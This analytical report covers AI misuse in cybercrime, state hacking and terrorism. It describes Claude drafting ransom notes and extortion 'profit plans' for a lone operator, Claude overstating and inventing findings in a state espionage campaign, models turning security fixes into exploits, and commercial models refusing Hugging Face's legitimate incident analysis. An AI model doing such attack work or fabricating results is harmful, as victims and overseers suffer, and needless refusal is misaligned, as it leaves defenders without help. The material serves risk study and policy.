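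| Researchers who set the ransom | Read the stolen accounts and worked out what each victim could afford |
| Negotiators | Wrote the ransom notes and planned how to increase the pressure |
| Personnel managers | Not needed |
| People who laundered the money | No reported role |

The ransom notes mentioned exact budget figures, employee numbers and the regulations each victim would be in trouble for breaking. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organization with selling its data or blackmailing its donors one by one.

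It is less clear how much skill the operator already had. Anthropic says in its summary of its cases that people with few technical skills now carry out operations that used to take years of training. But this operator had given Claude a file of his own preferred methods, which a beginner would be unlikely to have. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a sophisticated actor would previously have needed a team for this, and that one person could now do it with AI. His account suggests that AI replaced the team and that the operator already had some of the skill.

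A lone extortionist doesn't necessarily need AI. In 2020 a Finnish hacker demanded about €450,000 from Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics whose patient records he had stolen. The company refused, so he wrote to more than 20,000 patients individually and asked most of them for €200. They had every reason to be frightened, but a court later found that only 20 had paid, so he earned almost nothing. He had also accidentally published some of his own files along with the records, which helped the police identify him, and he went to prison.

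The pace is the new element in the case Anthropic describes. The operator's income is harder to establish, because ransom demands are only opening bids. Chainalysis has found that about 30 percent of ransomware negotiations end in payment. If five of the 17 victims paid in full, the operator would have made between $375,000 and $2.5 million in a month, a large income for one person. The true figure could be much lower, since victims usually bargain, and those who still have their files have less reason to pay. Anthropic banned the accounts after finding them.

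Anthropic has since estimated AI's share of the work in another case, an espionage campaign that it detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty targets, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and invented some, so people had to check them. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the evidence comes from one company writing about the misuse of its own product, and nobody has confirmed it independently. Anthropic has some interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps in its model appearing capable.

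### The wider criminal market

Most criminal use of AI is more ordinary than extortion by an AI agent. Anthropic's other examples include a shop for stolen payment cards, a service that creates false identities, a chatbot for romance fraud, and AI-written ransomware that its maker sold to other criminals.

*Malla* (2024), a study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University, examined 212 malicious AI services and projects found in 2023. Fourteen came from underground marketplaces, and the other 198 were on public sites where anyone could build and host a chatbot. Some vendors ran models without safeguards, while others passed their customers' requests on to a mainstream company's model. A criminal who buys from the second group is still using that company's hosted chatbot and may not know it.

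As with militants, forum evidence also misses people who get good results from an ordinary AI account, because unlike sellers, they don't advertise. Both studies predate capable agents, so they are poor evidence about how criminals use AI now.

Fraud may change more than ransomware because it uses so much labour. In 2023 the UN's human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were being held and forced to run online scams. These operations need buildings, guards and protection from corrupt officials, mainly to keep those people working. If AI can hold the conversations with victims, a fraudster might not need most of these things. This would be a rare case of AI removing a physical limit, although the fraudster would still need bank accounts to receive the money.

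### Months of preparation and twenty minutes of theft

The FBI blamed a state, North Korea, for the largest online theft on record, which North Korea denies. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They moved it in about 20 minutes, as Sabin reports in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (2026). The previous record was $1.4 billion, taken from the exchange Bybit.

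Greig (2026) summarizes Binance's own account of the theft in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. In June, a Binance engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malware. The company's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned a good deal about the engineer and his colleagues. They then held fake job interviews with employees, infected more devices, and compromised an internal AI tool. They also had an advanced method of getting transactions authorized.

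AI appears twice in this account, both times on the victim's side. The engineer wanted an AI tool, which gave the hackers something to imitate, and the company's own AI tool then became a way in. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post, argued that only the internal tool was new and that the other steps required no AI. The hackers may well have used AI to write messages or code, but their patience probably mattered more. Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. Very few criminal gangs could keep paying their people through 57 failures while waiting for one success.

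North Korea is a lagging actor too, but it has a state's organization and salaried hackers with years of practice, and its citizens can't easily leave for another employer. AI seems to be filling gaps in its workers' skills. Anthropic found that North Koreans who got remote jobs at technology companies under false identities appeared unable to do basic technical work, or write a professional message, without Claude. Their wages are meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. North Korea already had the organization and AI supplied the competence, which is roughly the reverse of how AI helped the lone extortionist.

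### Getting the money out

Thieves can take years to spend cryptocurrency they stole in minutes, because most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment. Investigators can follow stolen coins from one address to the next and ask exchanges to freeze them. AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026) reports Binance's statement that $2.85 billion, about 45 percent of the total, had been frozen or intercepted by early November. This figure is less certain than the rest because AiSeek is a news aggregator. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that, according to Binance, 98 percent of the affected token assets had been replenished by 31 October. Binance presumably covered the loss, since that is far more than anyone had recovered.

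An earlier theft shows how slow laundering can be without a state's help, and how little of the proceeds even a skilled hacker may be able to spend. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein, a technology entrepreneur, stole about 120,000 bitcoins, then worth some $70 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. Over the next five years he and his wife moved only about 25,000 of them, using accounts in false names and converting some of the money into gold and gift cards. Investigators then found the keys to the rest in a file he kept in online storage and seized about 94,000 bitcoins, by then worth $3.6 billion.

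AI could help launderers produce false documents and manage large numbers of accounts, but exchanges and investigators can also use it to spot those accounts and trace the payments. Launderers still need someone to exchange the stolen cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that person may cheat the thief or talk to the police. A hacker's risk of prosecution also depends on where he lives. If his country doesn't extradite its citizens, he may never be tried, and AI can't give that protection to a hacker in Helsinki.

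### What a risk model makes of it

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* tries to estimate how much AI adds to these risks. Its most detailed scenario is ransomware against small firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. The attackers are groups of about ten people with around $1 million. They are what criminals call affiliates, groups that rent their ransomware from a larger gang in return for a share of the ransom.

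The researchers first estimated the losses without AI, using published data that an outside expert reviewed. They assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has nine steps that can fail, from getting in to locking the files. Most of the steps are more likely than not to succeed, but an attempt has only a 6.4 percent chance of completing all nine. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly loss is about $102 million (10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million). Only about a fifth of this is ransom. The rest is the cost of recovery, so even here the criminals earn nothing from most of the harm.

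They then asked how the figures would change with AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers defined each level of AI ability by the hardest task the AI could complete on two hacking tests, so that the experts were all judging the same thing. For each level, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A computer simulation combined the results.

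Nine people could cover only this one scenario. For all nine scenarios in the study, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence officer. The detailed estimates for small-firm ransomware below come from those simulated specialists.

| | Without AI (researchers' estimate) | Best AI of autumn 2025 (language model) | AI that passes the hardest test tasks (language model) |
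|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | $103 million | $196 million |
| Range for the loss | Not simulated here | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The first two losses are almost identical but can't be compared, because the $102 million comes from a simple multiplication, while the later figures are the most likely values from a simulation with very skewed results. The ranges are so wide that the table is more useful for seeing what the model assumes than for making predictions, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

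The human experts' estimates of the risk added by AI were much higher than the language model's, in places over ten times as high. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were close, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of groups and attempts were up to 70 percent lower. No one knows yet whose estimates were right. AI has also advanced a lot since autumn 2025, so the last column may now be closer to the truth than the middle one.

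The number of new groups that AI brings into cybercrime depends on whether would-be attackers lack technical skill or lack organization and resources. If they mainly lack skill, AI should bring in many groups that have people and money but can't write the software. If they mainly lack money, criminal contacts and the ability to run a campaign without being caught, few new groups will appear. The language model's explanations differed mainly on this question, but the same model played all five characters, so the disagreement may only repeat an argument from its training data.

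But the human experts raised a similar point from their own knowledge. Some said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a gang to accept you, not the technical work. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could do without a gang by reusing old ransomware whose code is public, especially in countries with weak policing. The reply was that victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a name they know.

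They also disagreed about how AI would affect the number of attempts. AI can shorten the most time-consuming technical work, but a group that attacks more often also draws more attention. Several thought AI would make little difference to ransoms, because company policy often decides whether a victim pays and the police have professional negotiators.

The lone operator's case counts against the view that organization is the bottleneck. In the model, a ten-person group succeeds about 13 times a year (200 × 0.064). One person with Claude reached 17 organizations in a month, with no gang, no deposit and no known name. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model counts only attacks that both steal the data and lock the files, while Anthropic's count includes organizations that were only potentially affected. Even so, AI seems to have replaced a good part of the organization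 needed to carry out attacks, though the case provides much less evidence about whether it replaced the organization needed to get paid.

Across the other scenarios, the language model's estimates showed the largest increase from amateurs who trick small firms into paying invoices to the wrong account. This is plausible because the crime is mostly research and writing and doesn't require a gang. For ransomware against large firms, the estimates showed almost no increase in the number of attackers.

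### Whether criminals can run the best models

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think organized crime is unlikely to be among the main users of frontier AI, because running these models takes infrastructure and skills. But they add that lone operators and unskilled teams are already using AI, though not quite frontier AI, to scale up conventional attacks. They also call skilled labour the main limit on the number of attacks, and say that AI is removing that limit.

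Running a large model on one's own hardware takes far more money than using one through a commercial service. The developer of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $2 million. Nearly every lone operator would be unable to afford that, but it would have been about four days' income for Conti, the ransomware group. The lone extortionist avoided the hardware cost by using an ordinary commercial product. Much of online crime doesn't need the best model anyway, since small models that run on cheap hardware can handle the writing in many campaigns.

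The best models matter more for breaking into networks. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network was weakly defended, and newer open-weight models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of where capabilities are heading than of what is possible today. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a similar exercise cost only about £65, though it also found that the models were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

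A gang rich enough to run such a model privately can already afford hackers, so it gains mainly speed. Someone without a team gains more, because AI can do a team's work, but he usually has to rent the AI from a company that can cut him off. A middle option is to rent an open-weight model by the hour from a cloud company. In a letter that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, an association of American start-ups argues that most people will use the largest open-weight models this way, and that the cloud companies could check who their customers are and keep records of what they do.

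## Defenders and the time before capabilities spread

A hacking tool loses value as people fix the weaknesses it depends on. EternalBlue, for example, became less useful after Microsoft released a patch. An AI model that finds weaknesses by itself loses value in the same way. Suppose a model released in April can find 100 serious flaws in a common program, and the program's makers use it to fix 90 of them by September (invented figures). A criminal who has to wait until September for an equally good model can find only the remaining ten. He may need only one to break in, so fixing 90 percent of the flaws can prevent much less than 90 percent of the harm.

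Defenders can sometimes have an AI capability months before attackers do, whereas with drones they usually adapted after an armed group had started attacking, as Myanmar's army did. How much this head start helps depends on how long it lasts and what defenders get done in that time.

### How long the lag is

The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best models and a lagging actor getting it. Researchers usually estimate the lag by comparing the test scores of open-weight models with those of closed ones.

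The latest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind.

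Measuring the lag on the day an open-weight model is released gives its shortest value, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 93 days after a closed model first reached its score.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open-weight models because it counts them as having caught up if they beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations from resampled scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

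Even that may be too short. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that these models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 separate tasks, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on a few simulated networks,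 which had nobody defending them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

The lag has since stayed about the same, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. But the danger can still grow while the lag stays constant. In the spring of 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and open-weight models are now better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model.

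### Having a model and using it

A criminal with an account on a hosted chatbot can use a new capability immediately, unless the safeguards or the company's monitoring stop him. The lag of open-weight models is the time before people can use that capability without supervision.

Actual use can come long after a model's release. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later, but few armed groups or small gangs could afford the chips to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of when to publish AI models, recommends recording four dates for every release: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a particular kind of user can use the model. The last date matters most for estimating harm and is the hardest to find. Boko Haram, which used hosted chatbots, seems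 to have reached that point within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and only because trainers arrived.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. That test is closer than an average of exam scores to what a workshop would need from a model.

Defenders can also be slow to adopt new models. A large software company may use a new model on the day it is released, but a water utility may take years.

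### What has to happen during the head start

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards.

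Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms that it is real, the software's maker writes a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users install it. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are a count of discoveries, not of installed fixes. Once the capability spreads, attackers can use it to look for whatever flaws remain.

An open-weight developer can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Axios report appeared in mid-August and the model was widely available by the end of September, so the partners had at most about seven weeks.

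Governments can help get fixes out. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent, and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. The White House said the clearinghouse had begun receiving and ranking reports, but Commey points out that the announcement gave no figures on how long fixes take.

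### Where the head start is lost

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A programme that finds thousands of flaws produces thousands of fixes, and each might give an attacker a similar clue. Faster discovery could therefore make users less safe for a while, unless fixes also reach them faster.

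Firefox updates itself on most computers, but power stations and waterworks often run control systems designed decades ago, and updating one may mean stopping the plant. Many break-ins also don't rely on software flaws. In 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network through a remote-access account that needed only a password, and their ransomware led the company to stop delivering fuel to the eastern United States. A search for coding errors would have missed that account, though AI could also help operators check their accounts and settings.

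Poorer countries are less able to use the time before capabilities spread. A ministry may run software that its maker no longer supports and have no staff responsible for updates. It benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but a large foreign company has little reason to examine a tax system that only one small country uses. Shortages of money and attention also limit physical defence, and defenders in the Sahel and around Lake Chad rarely used anti-drone systems.

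Some harms have no fix comparable to a software update. A city can put barriers around a few squares but can't protect every market from a bomb. People will keep trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took almost a year to reach the public, longer than most estimates of the lag before capabilities spread. Governments could use a few months' warning to tighten controls on materials, if they moved faster than they usually have. Otherwise the delay helps people who would have been hurt in the meantime, but leaves the capability just as dangerous when it arrives.

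### A plan for giving defenders access first

A proposal from June 2025, ten months before Project Glasswing, describes how developers could deliberately give defenders a head start through "differential access". A developer would rate a model's hacking ability on a scale from no skill to that of a well-resourced state. The developer would then promote low-risk models widely, give verified users tiered access to riskier ones, and withhold the most dangerous from nearly everybody. Under the proposal, a few defenders should have access even in the strictest case, because otherwise they would be unprepared if an attacker stole the model or developed a similar one.

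The proposal prioritizes organizations based on how much other people depend on each one and how ready it is to use AI safely.

| Type of defender | Examples | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| "Keystone" defenders, which are critical and ready | Microsoft, Apple, large cloud and security companies, national cybersecurity agencies | Unclear law, older systems, reluctance to share information with competitors |
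| Critical organizations that are not ready | Operators of energy, water and transport systems | Equipment from before modern AI, isolated networks, regulatory paperwork, no AI specialists |
| "Force multipliers", which are less critical but ready | Independent security researchers, universities | Too numerous to supervise easily, and attackers may steal their logins |

The proposal gives four example schemes. In one, companies that build security products for infrastructure get early access and financial incentives. Another gives a large number of vetted researchers monitored access to capabilities that attackers could also use. A third brings together a small group of keystone defenders to find and fix flaws quickly. In the strictest scheme, the owner of a very capable model, perhaps a government, doesn't share it but uses it to test other organizations' defences. Those organizations get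 a list of their weaknesses without having to run any AI, but they still have to fix the weaknesses.

The proposal relies heavily on suppliers to protect organizations that aren't ready. A security company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks can adopt a model once and protect them all. This is probably the only realistic way to reach a small waterworks soon, but it makes the supplier a more attractive target. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update that the software company SolarWinds sent to about 18,000 organizations.

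The proposal also suggests that developers could agree on a standard head start, such as 90 days for major software companies to search their own products for flaws. With a lag of four months, that would leave about 30 days to deliver the last fixes and get users to install them. A large software company might deliver its fixes in that time, but many of its customers would not install them by then.

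### Whom withholding delays

In Commey's model, people who can't get one AI model look for a substitute. They may steal the original, buy access to it through an intermediary, train a copy on its answers, or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar. If well-funded attackers find a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding a model puts the defenders at a disadvantage.

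His main example assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. He also assumes that the chance of finding one is constant over time, so the share of a group still without a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by the average time. After a year, about 39 percent of the attackers (e^(−0.95)) and 50 percent of the defenders (e^(−0.70)) would still lack one. Publishing the model at the start would have given everyone in both groups access, closing this 11-point gap. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication would therefore help the defenders more.

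But publication also gives the model to opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, so nearly all of its capability is new to them. Publication can therefore narrow the gap between well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders while increasing the total capability available for harm. Which effect matters more depends on what each group does with the model.

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the company's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Besides the speed of finding substitutes, the main variables are

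- how much opportunistic misuse publication would cause
- how much protection additional defenders would produce, and how fast
- how far safeguards deter casual misuse, and how much they hinder legitimate work
- how costly it is that nobody can recall a published model
- the other benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition

He assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from a published model. Safeguards can still be worthwhile, because casual users may not bother to remove them or may not know how.

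Under his main assumptions, giving defenders access first does slightly better than publishing with safeguards. He also tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen variables. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders access first in 31.3 percent, company control in 18.3 percent, and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for company control rose to 32.3 percent when he widened the variables' ranges and fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed them.

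Some variables reverse the advice. Company control was best in only 2.5 percent of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 percent where it was in the highest quarter. Faster attackers strengthen the case for publication, because withholding delays them less, but only if the additional defenders provide real protection quickly.

A long head start may achieve little if attackers move much faster than defenders. Suppose selected defenders need two years on average to put protection in place (a rate of 0.5 per year), and attackers need three months on average to find a substitute (a rate of 4 per year). The chance that the defenders finish first within a one-year head start is 0.5/(0.5 + 4) × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11 percent. Extending the head start forever would barely raise this, because the attackers have usually found a substitute long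 before the year is up. If each side took five months on average instead, the defenders would finish first about half the time. Speeding up the defenders therefore helps much more than lengthening the head start.

The model fits the present situation imperfectly because it assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a rival company's open-weight release reaches both on the same day. Whoever uses it first then has the advantage. The release is also available to the opportunistic attackers, so withholding a single AI model delays them only until a comparable one is released.

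Commey classes well-organized criminals as sophisticated attackers, which fits a gang like Conti. Lone extortionists, small cells and many insurgencies look more like opportunistic attackers. Restricting access should therefore work better against them than against North Korea, but only while every developer with a comparable model also restricts access.

### The dispute over restricting access

People who want to restrict the most capable models argue that even a few months' delay lets defenders fix a lot, and that nobody can undo a mistaken publication. Their opponents argue that determined attackers get the capability anyway, so restrictions mainly delay small defenders and ordinary users.

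The best case for the opponents comes from Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

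The incident shows that safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency. It is weaker evidence that open-weight models protect organizations generally, because Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers who could run a large model at short notice. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified emergency responders a mode with fewer refusals and careful record-keeping. That would have solved the refusal problem without anyone publishing a model, although some organizations would still not want to send their evidence to an outside company.

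Restricting open-weight models also hurts ordinary users, because these models can be cheaper and more private. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far as the older Claude model. A clinic can also use an open-weight model while keeping its patients' records on its own computers. Attackers get the same benefits.

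Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic, which warned about GLM-5.3, sells closed models that compete with it, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. Commey points out that a company that withholds a model keeps its subscription income whether or not this makes anyone safer, while a company that publishes one can undercut a competitor and leave others to suffer the harm from misuse.

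Supporters of restriction need to show that the attackers they worry about can't get the capability another way during the delay, and that defenders use the time to install protection. Counting the flaws defenders find isn't enough. Supporters of publication need to show that the additional defenders protect systems, and that this protection outweighs what opportunistic attackers gain. Commey lists most of these quantities as unmeasured, including how long defenders take to install protection after getting a model and how many attackers only public release would enable.

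For software, the case for giving defenders a short head start is already stronger than the case for withholding a model indefinitely. Waiting a few months does little harm to most users, and software companies can record how many customers have installed a fix. A company achieves less by withholding a model indefinitely when others publish comparable models within months. For harms that defenders can't fix in advance, a head start is less useful, but so is publishing the model, because it would help few defenders.

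## How motive, attempts and bottlenecks combine

A head start for defenders lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. It doesn't affect how many people want to attack, and it may not affect how many die when an attack gets through. Researchers often keep these apart by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

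Expected harm is an average over many possible years. For example, a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people means ten expected deaths a year, although nobody would die in most years.

Kempkey and colleagues apply this formula to catastrophic terrorism. They ask which of the three numbers will rise as skills spread beyond war zones, as AI helps people plan attacks, and as AI helps separate groups work together. Each cell in the table gives their judgment for the near term and then for when AI is more advanced.

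| Source of change | More attempts | More success | Worse attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI help with planning | A realistic possibility, then likely | A realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI help with coordination | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |

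The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent. Kempkey and colleagues use them for the chance that a number will rise at all, so a "highly likely" rise could still be very small.

They think war-zone skills make people better at attacks they already wanted to carry out, without making more people want to attack. They cite a study by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to take part in a plot at home. Plots involving these veterans, however, were more likely to kill. One in nine is still far above the rate among the general public, though people who volunteered for a foreign war were probably already more willing to use violence.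 Skill can also affect what a group decides to attempt. The Azawad Liberation Front probably would not have sent 25 drones to Gao without pilots to fly them.

### Why most armed groups hold back

Most armed groups could kill more people than they do. Many depend on local people for recruits, money and shelter, and indiscriminate killing puts that support at risk. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a splinter group, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Outrage among Irish nationalists led the group to declare a ceasefire within weeks. A biological attack would be even harder to confine to the enemy. CSIS points out that even Islamic State has constituents and wouldn't want large numbers of them to fall ill.

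Groups also have to consider retaliation. Al-Qaeda lost its refuge in Afghanistan within about three months of the September 11 attacks. State sponsors have similar worries, and usually prefer attacks they can deny and keep limited. According to CSIS, sponsors may hesitate to give a group advanced AI because the group could develop abilities they never intended it to have.

Existing methods also work well enough. According to CSIS, guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. If a group spends a year on a new weapon and it fails, the group loses money and time, embarrasses itself, and may show the police where its members are.

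AI mostly affects this last reason, because it can make an unfamiliar method cheaper and less likely to fail. It does little to stop supporters from being disgusted or an enemy from striking back.

The restraint is also narrow. Boko Haram's war has killed tens of thousands of people, and al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 in one morning using hijacked aircraft. Many groups that have never sought a biological weapon have been willing to kill large numbers of people with ordinary weapons.

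### The exceptions

CSIS expects the greater danger to come from cults, nihilists and others who want mass death or the collapse of society instead of political change. Many of them have no supporters to lose. The FBI now classes some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists", who act mainly out of hatred for society and a wish to bring it down.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that one thing has protected the public: the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the skill without giving him the expert's reasons to hold back.

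Amodei argues that skilled attackers are rare, and the several he names don't contradict this. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Amodei also names Aum Shinrikyo.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that an attack that takes months, even with AI guiding every step, may need more patience than most disturbed people have. A disease can also infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists have often been patient. The September 11 hijackers, for example, prepared for well over a year.

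### How many have tried

Incident databases give a rough idea of how often groups have pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents seek such weapons, cites a database with 517 cases in which non-state actors pursued them between 1990 and 2017, of which 224 ended in use. That averages about 18 cases and eight uses a year worldwide. The Global Terrorism Database, a more general record of attacks, omits plots that never led to use.

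The newest count, by Binder (2025) at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024. An earlier version had 565 events up to 2020, which suggests only about seven a year since then, well below the earlier average. The comparison is rough because START updated and combined some of its databases between the two counts (START, *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal*, 2025), and because recent plots can take years to become public.

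*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 965 deaths from chemical agents in the earlier version, 19 from biological agents, and none from radiological or nuclear ones. That is an average of 2.2 deaths per chemical event and 0.15 per biological event. An ordinary bomb in a market often kills more people, which helps explain why groups keep using bombs.

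Casualty figures differ widely between databases. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* lists 353 chemical incidents but only 44 deaths, less than a twentieth of the figure from Tin and colleagues, even though it covers 20 more years. It lists seven deaths in the Tokyo subway attack, which killed at least 13. Different definitions of terrorism may explain some of the gap, but the paper's casualty totals are probably too low.

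None of these counts includes people who considered such an attack and gave up before anyone noticed. If AI keeps some of them from giving up, recorded attempts will rise even if the number of people with the motive stays the same.

### Whether easier means create new attempts

Boko Haram comes closest to a test case. Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. ADF Magazine reports that neither of the group's factions has been able to acquire any. The group seems to have had some interest in such weapons and AI teams that could have researched them, but the former members described using AI only for conventional attacks.

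This could mean that the interest was weak, that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 weren't good enough to turn it into an attempt, or that commanders preferred weapons they understood. A few people saying that a group once considered something isn't evidence of a programme, and members who left in 2024 can't know what the group has considered since.

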